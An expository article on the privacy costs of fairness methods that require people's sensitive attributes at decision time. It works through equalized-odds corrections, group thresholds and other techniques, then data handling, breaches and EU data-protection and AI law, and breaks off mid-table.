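# Privacy risks of fairness methods that need sensitive attributes at prediction time

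## Group fairness and the moments at which a sensitive attribute is used

Group fairness is the requirement that an automated decision system produce equal statistics, such as approval rates or error rates, for different groups of people. The groups are usually defined by characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex, religion and disability. Some methods for meeting this requirement change only how the system is trained, while others need each new person's group membership at the moment of decision, which raises a privacy problem.

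In an invented example, a lender uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. The lender finds that the model makes different errors in two groups of applicants, group 0 and group 1, and adds a correction to the model's output. The correction randomly rejects one in five of the applicants the model approved in group 0, and randomly approves one in ten of those the model rejected in group 1. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced corrections of this kind. If the model rejects a new applicant, the rejection stands in group 0 but has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed in group 1, so the lender needs to know the applicant's group before it can make the final decision.

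### Classifiers and fairness criteria

The lender's model is a classifier, a function that predicts an uncertain outcome from what is known about a person. These known facts, such as income and credit history, are the features X. The outcome Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The prediction is Ŷ, and Ŷ = 1 means approval. The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic that defines the groups between which the lender wants fairness. Many classifiers first compute a score R and then approve everyone whose score is above a threshold.

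Two error statistics matter most. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who get a positive decision, here the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who get one, here the share of would-be defaulters. Before any correction, the lender's model has these results on 2,000 past applicants:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
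| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, and approved | 480 | 240 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| Would default, but approved | 140 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 62% | 36% |

Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in every group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The model misses it by 26 percentage points. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group:

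Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The model also violates equalized odds, because its true positive rate and false positive rate both differ between the groups. The correction satisfies equalized odds by bringing the true positive rate to 64% and the false positive rate to 28% in both groups. The corrected decisions still violate demographic parity, because the approval rate is 49.6% in group 0 and 42.4% in group 1.

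That conflict is general. If p is the share of a group that would repay, the group's approval rate is p times the true positive rate plus (1 − p) times the false positive rate. When two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their approval rates can be equal only if the true and false positive rates are equal, so that the decision is unrelated to repayment. The textbook chapter *Classification* proves a version of this result for both scores and yes-or-no decisions.

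Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity allows a lender to pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds permits a perfect predictor, but real predictors are imperfect, and a model that is more accurate for one group has to give up that advantage to meet the criterion. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

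The choice of fairness criterion can greatly affect a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute, to model a hypothetical lender that profits when more than 82% of borrowers avoid default. The most profitable policy set a separate score threshold for each racial group. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures may overstate the cost of fairness, because the study could adjust only the thresholds and not retrain the score itself. Every policy except the single threshold has a privacy drawback, because the lender must know the applicant's race to apply it.

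Leaving the attribute out does not ensure fairness either. The single threshold satisfied none of the three criteria in the credit data, and a model without access to race or sex can often reconstruct them from other features. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such correlation reveals little, but the many in a browsing history can together predict gender fairly well.

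### Training, auditing and prediction time

A developer can use the sensitive attribute in training to build a system that makes fair decisions. This requires past records that contain X, A and Y together. The lender's correction came from such records, because the fractions "one in five" and "one in ten" depend on the model's errors in each group.

Auditing means measuring a system's results by group, before or after it goes into service. The table above is an audit, and compiling it required knowing A for the people in it. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, describe the problem this creates for credit card companies, which are not allowed to ask applicants about race but must prove that their decisions do not discriminate.

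Prediction time, also called test time or inference time, is when the finished system decides a new case. Here the lender needs the attribute of each identifiable applicant, for as long as the system runs. For training and auditing, a sample of past cases can be enough, and the individual values need not be certain. Mozannar and colleagues show how to recover group statistics from randomized response, in which people report their true attribute only with a set probability. This relies on averaging over many people, which is not possible in a decision about one applicant.

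A group-aware rule takes the sensitive attribute of each new case as an input, so its prediction has the form h(X, A), or in the lender's case a function of the model's output and A. A group-blind rule has the form h(X), though a developer may have used A heavily in building it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study this combination under the name "disparate learning processes", in which the learning algorithm uses the attribute but the resulting classifier does not take it as an input.

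The two settings differ in how much information the rule has about a person's group. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) calls them attribute-aware and attribute-blind, and expresses the difference through the probability that a person belongs to group 1. In the blind setting, this probability is conditional on the person's features and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, while in the aware setting it is either 0 or 1. If 70% of applicants with the same features belong to group 1, an attribute-blind rule must treat all these applicants alike, whereas an attribute-aware rule can treat the 70% differently from the other 30%.

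Researchers also sort fairness methods by the stage at which they act, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) does. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training objective so that the model learns to be both accurate and fair. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, as the lender's correction does.

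The stage at which a method intervenes does not determine whether it needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Post-processing methods often do, but in-processing methods can too. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2019) gives an in-processing algorithm that does not need the attribute at prediction time, and a variant that does. The variant achieves a better trade-off between accuracy, fairness and privacy, but for a weaker fairness criterion that equalizes only false positive rates.

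### Differential privacy

The privacy in that trade-off has a precise meaning. Differential privacy is a guarantee about a randomized algorithm M that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let O be any set of possible outputs. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

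Since D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality holds in both directions. A common looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Jagielski and colleagues also use a narrower version for fairness work, in which D and D′ agree on everyone's features and outcomes and differ only in one person's sensitive attribute, A, so it guarantees privacy only for that attribute.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the output can depend on any one person. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever that person's data are, which makes it both perfectly private and useless as a summary of the data. Larger values allow more dependence.

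Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows everything in the dataset except one person's attribute, and thinks it 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9) that this person belongs to group 1. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's 10% can rise to about 11%, and with ε = 1, to about 23%. With ε = 7, an example from Ted's blog post *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, it can rise to more than 99%. Readers therefore need to know ε to judge how much protection a system with differential privacy gives.

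Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning general facts about a population and applying them to a person. If postcode predicts race perfectly in some city, a differentially private analysis may reveal the pattern, and a company that holds its customers' postcodes can then infer their race. Jagielski and colleagues openly accept this limit and aim to prevent leakage beyond what such correlations already allow.

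The other limit is that differential privacy protects only people whose data is in the dataset. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as quantifying the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset". If M is the lender's training procedure, the dataset is the 2,000 past applicants, so the guarantee covers them but not a new applicant who states a group so that the trained system can decide their case. Protecting the new applicant would require a separate guarantee that treats their own attribute as the data and the decision as the output.

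### The privacy argument against group-aware rules

The case against using the attribute at prediction time rests on four premises.

1. Some fairness methods need the sensitive attribute of every new case. The lender's correction is one, and researchers continue to develop others. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, propose a method that randomizes between group-specific thresholds in order to satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

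2. An organisation that uses such a method must therefore collect the attribute from each person, transmit it to the system that decides and keep it, at least for a time. Applicants have to hand over sensitive information before they learn the outcome. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) counts access to the attribute at test time among the limitations that "greatly hurt" the practical use of post-processing.

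3. Decisions that depend on the attribute carry information about it. If the same features lead to approval more often in group 1 than in group 0, an approval is some evidence that the applicant belongs to group 1. This premise does not rely on a stolen database or a careless employee, because the channel is the decision itself.

4. Someone can extract that information. In an attribute inference attack, an attacker combines a model's behaviour with other knowledge about a person to learn a sensitive attribute. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the idea to work on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where an attacker who knew a patient's background details used the recommended dose to infer genetic markers. Later studies asked when such attacks achieve more than imputation, which is guessing the missing attribute from its correlation with the known features, without using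 the model at all.

The conclusion is that group-aware methods carry a privacy risk that group-blind methods avoid. Supporting it requires showing that supplying the attribute at prediction time exposes people to something beyond the risks already present in a group-blind system. An example of a group-aware system that leaks private information is not enough, because a group-blind system may also have used the attribute in training, its operator may still hold the attribute for audits, and its decisions may still correlate with group membership through the features.

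## Fairness methods that need the attribute of every new case

The first premise of the privacy argument is that some fairness methods need the sensitive attribute of every new case. We can check this by looking at how each method computes a decision, starting with the correction that Hardt and colleagues introduced. According to *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), that correction prompted hundreds of papers trying to improve on it.

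### The equalized-odds correction

The correction starts from a finished model whose decision Ŷ is 0 or 1. It replaces Ŷ with a new decision Ỹ that depends only on Ŷ, the attribute A and chance. With two groups, four probabilities describe any such rule completely:

p(ŷ, a) = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a), for ŷ = 0 and 1 and for each group a.

In each group, p(1, a) is the chance that an approval stands, and p(0, a) is the chance that a rejection turns into an approval. If the original model has true positive rate T and false positive rate F in group a, the corrected rates are

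new true positive rate = T · p(1, a) + (1 − T) · p(0, a)

new false positive rate = F · p(1, a) + (1 − F) · p(0, a).

The two new rates are linear in the unknown probabilities, and so is the expected loss, which is the average penalty for wrong decisions, using penalties the developer sets for false approvals and false rejections. The developer can therefore find the rule with the lowest expected loss by solving a linear program that keeps the two new rates equal across groups and every probability between 0 and 1. Standard software solves a problem of this size almost instantly.

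The program's input is the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y. With two groups, this is eight proportions, such as the share of past applicants who belonged to group 1 and would have repaid but were rejected. (The private version by Jagielski and colleagues adds noise to these proportions.) The lender does not need the features X to solve the program or apply the result. For a new applicant, the lender looks up the probability that matches the model's decision and the applicant's group, then draws a random number.

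The solution can also be drawn on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In each group, the lender could reject everyone, approve everyone, keep the model's decisions or reverse them all. These four policies form the corners of a quadrilateral, and randomly mixing them can produce any point inside it but none outside. A fair rule must lie in both groups' quadrilaterals, and the program finds the shared point with the lowest expected loss.

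The lender cannot avoid using A here. Suppose it applied the same two probabilities, p(1) and p(0), to everyone. The difference between the groups' new true positive rates would then be

(T₁ − T₂) · (p(1) − p(0)),

where T₁ and T₂ are the original rates. If these differ, the gap closes only when p(1) = p(0), so that approval no longer depends on the model at all. The same holds for false positive rates. A lender that sees only the model's yes or no must therefore use the attribute to equalize the error rates, or else replace the model with a lottery.

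### A worked example

A simpler invented case has two groups of 1,000 people, and half of each group deserves a positive decision. The base classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both.

Every combination of error rates that is reachable in group 2 is also reachable in group 1, where the classifier is more accurate. If false acceptances and false rejections cost the same, the best combination for group 2 is the one it already has. The correction therefore leaves group 2 alone and moves group 1 to the same point. Let k be the chance that an acceptance in group 1 stands, and r the chance that a rejection becomes an acceptance:

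0.8k + 0.2r = 0.6

0.2k + 0.8r = 0.2.

Adding the equations gives k + r = 0.8, and subtracting the second from the first gives k − r = 0.667. So k = 0.733 and r = 0.067. In group 1, the correction rejects accepted people with probability 0.267 and accepts rejected people with probability 0.067.

| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving people accepted, of 500 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
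| Undeserving people accepted, of 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share accepted | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The groups' acceptance rates also become equal, because the same fraction of each group is deserving. On average, about 133 people in group 1 lose a positive decision, of whom 107 deserved it. About 33 others in group 1 gain one, of whom 27 did not deserve it. Nobody in group 2 gains anything. The user guide of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, warns that randomized corrections can have this effect, which philosophers call "leveling down".

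The result holds as long as the loss from a false acceptance is between half and three times the loss from a false rejection. The fair rule with the lowest loss rejects everyone above that range and accepts everyone below it.

After the correction, a person whom the base classifier accepts always gets a positive decision if they are in group 2, but has only a 73% chance of one if they are in group 1. Because of this difference, a decision can reveal something about the person's group.

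### Group-specific thresholds

If the model produces a score rather than a yes or no, the developer can set a separate threshold t(a) for each group a so that the error rates match. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) describes threshold optimisation as a popular class of post-processing methods.

Each threshold gives a group one pair of false and true positive rates, and these pairs form the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity equalizes only true positive rates, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same pair of rates, but their curves may not meet at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a random choice between two thresholds within a group.

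Fairlearn's version, ThresholdOptimizer, requires the sensitive attribute for every prediction. The guide demonstrates it on a model that predicts readmission from the hospital records of diabetes patients. When ThresholdOptimizer equalizes true positive rates between the sexes, it always flags a man with a score of 0.107 for readmission but has a 37% chance of flagging a woman with the same score.

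In a second demonstration, the tool equalizes both error rates across racial categories. The model's ROC curve is highest for Asian patients, so the tool has to worsen its predictions for them. It ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and instead flags a random 51% of those patients. It ignores the score for 7.1% of Caucasian patients.

Allowing a small difference in error rates between groups can remove the randomness. Cruz and Hardt extend the linear program to allow a chosen difference, and in their illustration a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group use a fixed threshold. The thresholds differ by group, so the rule still needs the attribute.

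### Separate models for each group

A developer can also use a different model for each group. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) train several classifiers on each group's data, each approving a different number of people. They then choose the combination of one classifier per group that minimizes a joint loss, which weighs errors against differences between the groups. The finished system looks up a person's group and applies that group's classifier.

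In the motivating example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. No single linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate in both groups at once. Including the group as an input does not help, because the classifier still gives the feature the same weight for everyone. Training a separate linear classifier for each group eliminates the errors.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, using one classifier for all groups, rather than a separate one for each, raises the expected loss by at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear separators and decision trees of limited size. Real data are usually less extreme. On 47 public datasets, separate classifiers often improved performance and much less often reduced it. However, these experiments used the first two-valued feature in each dataset in place of a real sensitive attribute.

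The method also has a technical limit, because its efficient selection step works only if raising error rates never lowers the joint loss when the number of approvals in each group is fixed. A loss that penalizes unequal false negative rates, the natural way to express equal opportunity, does not meet this condition.

### BiasGuard

Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGuard*, present a post-processing method for systems that their operators cannot retrain. For each new record, BiasGuard takes these steps:

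1. It makes a copy of the record with the protected attribute flipped, for example from male to female.
2. It asks the model for a prediction on both versions.
3. If the two decisions agree, it keeps the original prediction.
4. If they differ, it generates synthetic records from the opposite group that resemble the person, and averages the model's predictions for them.
5. The final score is the mean of that average and the original prediction.

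BiasGuard needs the value of the sensitive attribute to flip it, and the flip can change the decision only if the underlying model takes the attribute as an input. For a group-blind model, the predictions before and after the flip would always agree, so BiasGuard would have no effect.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested BiasGuard with random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on five datasets with sex, age or race as the attribute. BiasGuard reduced the equalized-odds gap by 31% on average and accuracy by 0.09%. Threshold optimization increased the gap by 16% on average, but only because of Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, where the gap rose from 0.057 to 0.141. It reduced the gap on three of the other four datasets, and on COMPAS, which contains criminal records, it reduced the gap more than BiasGuard did. BiasGuard was 11 to 31 times slower than the unmodified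 model, but it processed all 32,561 Adult records in about 100 seconds.

### Methods that use the attribute only in training

Other methods use the attribute to train the model but can make predictions without it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training runs. After each run, the algorithm measures how much the classifiers trained so far violate the fairness criterion and adjusts the penalties for errors on the training examples. If the criterion is demographic parity and group 1 has too many approvals, the algorithm raises the penalty for approving members of group 1 and lowers it for members of group 2. With two groups of equal size, these adjustments are equal and opposite.

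The final rule picks one of the resulting classifiers at random for each decision. The attribute affects only the costs during training, so every classifier has the form h(X), and the random choice does not depend on the person's group.

In experiments on four datasets, this method generally matched or beat post-processing. Agarwal and colleagues included the sensitive attribute A among the features so that every method had the same information. The experiments therefore do not show how well this method performs without A.

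Adversarial debiasing trains a predictor of the outcome against an adversary, a second model that predicts the attribute from the predictor's output (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018, *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*). For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so it can succeed only if the output carries further information about the group. Each training step makes the predictor more accurate and the attribute harder for the adversary to predict.

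On Adult, this raised the false positive rate for women from 2.5% to 6.5% and lowered it for men from 9.2% to 7.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The adversary is used only during training, but the predictor may still use the attribute afterward. Zhang and colleagues write that the predictor usually has access to it, "though this is not strictly necessary", and the columns they used for Adult include sex.

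In a small simulation in the same paper, a predictor received group membership and a noisy measurement that was higher on average in one group. After debiasing for demographic parity, the predictor gave group membership a negative weight that exactly cancelled the measurement's correlation with the group. This rule needs the group of every new case, so a developer who wants a group-blind system must keep A out of the predictor's inputs.

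### Why practitioners choose post-processing

Some fairness methods need the attribute only in training. An organisation might still choose post-processing, which needs it for every decision, mainly because post-processing does not require changing the model. A bank may buy its scores from a vendor that retrains on its own schedule, or receive them through an interface that does not show how the model works. It can still use post-processing, which needs only the model's outputs, the attribute and a sample of past outcomes.

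The reductions method also treats the learning algorithm as a black box. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias mitigation methods, lists one version of the method as compatible with any learner that produces yes-or-no predictions. But the method requires running that learner many times on the training data, which a bank that buys its scores cannot do.

Cruz and Hardt also argue that earlier comparisons of performance often put post-processing at a disadvantage, by starting it from a weaker model or by requiring exact equality while other methods could leave a gap. To fix the first problem, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so post-processing can start from the best scores available.

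They trained 11,000 models across 11 scenarios and six datasets. In the main experiments, the attribute was race, with four groups. For each dataset, they took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and varied its group thresholds. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error. Post-processing also took little compute, whereas the main version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model of the same type.

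This is strong evidence for tabular data, the only kind in the study. However, the best starting model was an ordinary one on only two of the five main datasets, and came from a fairness method on the other three. An organisation that can only adjust a vendor's scores might therefore not do as well.

Theory supports these findings. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is close to the true probability of the outcome, post-processing it is close to the best any fair rule can do. This probability is conditional on both the features X and the sensitive attribute A. Both the theorem and the experiments therefore show what is achievable when the attribute is available, but not how much an organisation would lose by not asking for it.

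### Where the correction helps and where it harms

The September 2026 study *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations from seven independent sources, as two evaluations used the same law school data. It trained three standard models in each domain and applied ThresholdOptimizer to two or three of them, once for demographic parity and once for equalized odds. The table shows the demographic parity gap for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

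| Evaluation | Attribute | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice (COMPAS) | Race | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| Income (US census survey) | Race | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| Law school | Race | 0.351 | 0.030 |
| Benchmark corpus (same law school data) | Race | 0.342 | 0.014 |
| Consumer credit | Income band | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Agricultural lending | Business type | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Healthcare | Race | 0.092 | 0.013 |
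| Education (mathematics) | Sex | 0.237 | 0.215 |

Across all the corrected models, the demographic parity constraint reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05.

The five failures among the large gaps seem to come mostly from how the study measured and fitted the correction. Four were in the criminal justice and income data, where the extreme values came from very small groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With groups of fewer than 30 test records excluded, all four became improvements. The fifth was a random forest in the education data, whose gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. The study had chosen the thresholds on the forest's training records, which the forest fitted almost perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap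 fell to 0.007. The same problem could explain some of the poor results for thresholds in the BiasGuard comparison, which also used random forests.

The harm in agricultural lending had no such explanation. Both corrected models there started out almost perfectly even and became less so. With the equalized-odds constraint, gradient boosting's error-rate gap rose from 0.073 to 0.177. The groups were types of business, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

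In consumer credit, a fairness statistic can hide harm. Before the correction, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest, and afterwards the ratio was 0.97. But the predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The correction may not be the only cause, because the study also switched to thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight.

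The size of the existing gap matters most when an organisation is deciding whether to ask every applicant for a sensitive attribute. If the gap is small, the organisation could take on the privacy risk and end up with less equal decisions. It can measure the gap on a sample of past cases, with enough people in each group, before collecting the attribute from everyone.

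## Collecting, storing and lawfully using the attribute for each decision

The second premise of the privacy argument is that an organisation using a group-aware rule must collect each person's sensitive attribute, send it to the system that makes the decision and store it for at least some time. How widely the attribute is passed on and how long it is stored depend on the system's design and the records the organisation has to keep.

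### The path of one record

Suppose a lender uses the correction from the worked example, where an applicant in group 1 whom the base classifier accepts still has a 26.7% chance of rejection. A woman applies online and states on the form that she belongs to group 1. In a typical web system, her answer can reach these places:

| Point | Who can read the attribute there | How long it can remain |
|---|---|---|
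| Application form | Branch staff who help with the form, and outside companies whose scripts run on the page | Minutes, or longer if the site saves drafts |
| Transmission | Network staff at the lender, once the encrypted connection ends | Seconds |
| Model service | Engineers who run the service | Seconds |
| Logs | Engineers, security staff and analysts | Weeks to years |
| Backups | Administrators who can restore old copies | Until the copy expires |
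| Vendors | Staff of hosting and monitoring companies | As long as the contract allows |
| Appeals file | Case handlers, lawyers, and possibly a regulator or court | Until the time limit for complaints has passed |

Ordinary encryption protects her answer on its way across the internet, but the lender's servers need the readable value to apply the correction.

The lender can still limit who sees the attribute. Because the correction uses only the classifier's decision and the group, the lender can run it as a small separate program, so the attribute never reaches the main model or its vendor. This is harder with other group-aware methods. BiasGuard, for example, must send the attribute to the model as part of the record, because it compares the model's predictions for the attribute's true and flipped values.

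Logs are easy to overlook. A service that records every request to help engineers find faults will store the applicant's group with her application number and the decision, and the nightly backup will then copy the log. If the lender later deletes her group from its main database, the copies in the log and the backup remain.

Appeals create a harder problem. Suppose the base classifier accepts the applicant, the random draw rejects her, and she complains. To check the decision, the lender needs the classifier's output, her group and the random number. Without her group, it cannot show that it applied the right probability, but keeping her group means holding a file that links it to her name and the decision. Record-keeping rules can determine whether the lender must keep this information. In the United States, Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, requires lenders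 to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision.

The premise therefore holds fully for collection and transmission, but only partly for storage. The algorithm needs the attribute for only a fraction of a second. The lender stores it longer because it needs to explain and check decisions, and because of careless logging, which it can avoid.

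### How a live record differs from a training or audit set

What matters for the privacy argument is how much live use adds to the exposure that training and audits already create.

Using the attribute for each decision means collecting it from many more people than calculating the correction does. The correction in the worked example came from 2,000 past cases. A lender that receives 100,000 applications a year would collect the attribute from 500,000 people in five years, or 250 times as many. For bias testing, a sample is often enough, as van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, a legal analysis of European rules. A live system needs the attribute from every applicant because it must make a decision about each one.

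An audit set can also have an end date, a short list of authorised analysts, and random codes in place of names. The live system keeps receiving new records for as long as it runs, and it cannot unlink a record from a person's identity before making a decision, because the decision has to reach that person.

Each person's attribute must also be correct in the live system, because an error changes that person's chances. In the worked example, some applicants have a reason to misstate their group, because someone whom the base classifier accepts is certain of approval in group 2 but not in group 1. A lender worried about this may ask for documents or check other databases, and so collect more than the attribute itself.

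*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a fairness monitoring system for a European recruitment platform with over 10 million candidates. Candidates provide sensitive data to an independent third party only after they learn the outcome of their application, and the hiring company cannot see who took part, so candidates need not fear that answering or refusing will affect the result. A group-aware rule cannot offer the same protection because it needs the sensitive data before the decision is made.

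The contrast is weaker where an organisation already collects the attribute from everyone for monitoring. American mortgage lenders, for instance, have to ask applicants about their ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. A group-aware rule would require them to collect little new data, but it would move existing data from a monitoring file into the decision system, where more people and programs could read it.

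### Clinical scores that require sensitive facts

Some medical risk scores already need sensitive facts about each new person. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) mentions two. SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, includes whether the patient has AIDS. The Denver HIV Risk Score, which helps clinics find people at higher risk of HIV infection, includes self-reported sexual practices.

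Both scores use these facts to improve accuracy, not to equalize error rates between groups. AIDS affects a patient's chance of survival, and sexual practices affect the chance of infection. The scores still show two ways a prediction can add to exposure. A hospital usually knows about an AIDS diagnosis already, because it needs the information for treatment, so SAPS II mainly adds another use and another copy. The Denver score can lead a clinic to record something it would not otherwise have known, as a lender does when it starts asking for race.

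The two settings also differ in what people get in return. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a standard for this exchange, which they call fair use. Every group that provides personal information should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without it, and no group should do better with the predictions meant for another group. Many models fail this standard. In one example, adding sex and age group to a model that screens for sleep apnea reduced its overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

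The equalized-odds correction in the worked example uses the attribute without making anyone's decision more accurate. A patient who answers questions about sex may get a better estimate of their own risk in return. A loan applicant who states their race contributes to equality between groups, which may be worth having, but bears the privacy risk personally.

### Breaches that exposed group membership beside decisions

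Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) warn in *Blind Justice* that widely providing sensitive data increases the harm a breach can do, even if people trust the organisation that holds it. They are discussing the data that developers need to train and check fair models, so the warning also applies to group-blind systems. Collecting the attribute for every decision increases the potential loss.

There seems to be no public record of a breach of a system that used a fairness constraint. The nearest cases are two intrusions at American universities in 2025, which exposed admissions records. In March, a hacker replaced New York University's website with charts of admitted students' test scores by race and posted files on more than three million applicants, according to the student newspaper Washington Square News. Later that year, a hacker stole records from Columbia University. Bloomberg reported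 that the data covered 2.5 million applications going back decades and included whether Columbia had accepted each applicant. The New York Times then used the stolen data to report which race boxes a candidate for mayor of New York had ticked on a 2009 application that Columbia rejected.

The universities had collected race on ordinary application forms, not through a fairness-constrained model. The cases therefore do not show how often group-aware systems leak, but they show what can happen to the kind of file such a system may create. The 2009 application became news 16 years after it had served its purpose. In both cases, the hackers said they wanted to show that the university still favoured some racial groups after the Supreme Court restricted the practice in 2023. To do so, they needed race and outcome together, and a group-aware lender would keep both in its appeals files.

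A lender that audits a group-blind model may hold the same combination. The additional risk depends on whether the audit covers a sample or everyone, and on how soon the lender deletes the data.

### European law

In the European Union, several principles in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bear directly on group-aware rules. Under purpose limitation, a lender that collected ethnicity for an audit cannot simply reuse it to decide applications. Data minimisation requires the lender to use no more data than it needs, so an adequate group-blind method would count against collecting the attribute from everyone. Storage limitation requires the lender to delete the attribute, or remove its link to the applicant's identity, once the purpose no longer requires that link. A lender that keeps the attribute for appeals would have to justify how long it does so.

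Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. EU directives ban discrimination on six grounds, and van Bekkum notes that four of these are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two are age and gender, so a correction between men and women does not need an Article 9 exception, but the same correction between ethnic groups does.

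Explicit consent is one exception, but it has to be freely given, which is doubtful when the organisation asking also decides on a job or a loan. Another exception covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created such a permission for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems in employment, education and essential services. It allowed them to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it.

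That permission covered biases in the datasets for training, validation and testing, but not live decisions. Van Bekkum concluded that providers could not use it for "bias monitoring during actual use". Deployers could not use it at all. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) similarly found that the AI Act's rules against discrimination mainly concern a system's input data, not its outputs.

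The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission, which is still tied to the duty to examine their datasets for bias. The new article's second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, but imposes no duty to look for bias. The regulation postpones many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but providers can already use the permission to prepare.

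The first draft required processing to be only "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), from the EU's two data protection bodies, supported the extension in principle but called for the stricter standard and for a limit to cases where bias could do serious harm. The final text restored strict necessity for everyone and limited the new paragraph to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

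It is less clear whether Article 4a permits a lender to use ethnicity in each live decision. Two features of the text favour the lender. First, the permission covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, and a group-aware rule is a form of correction. Second, the paragraph on deployers does not mention training, validation or testing datasets, and the preamble justifies including deployers on the ground that their own actions could cause bias.

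The conditions in Article 4a point the other way. They suit a project with an end much better than a permanent part of a decision system:

| Condition | One-off audit | Group-aware rule in use |
|---|---|---|
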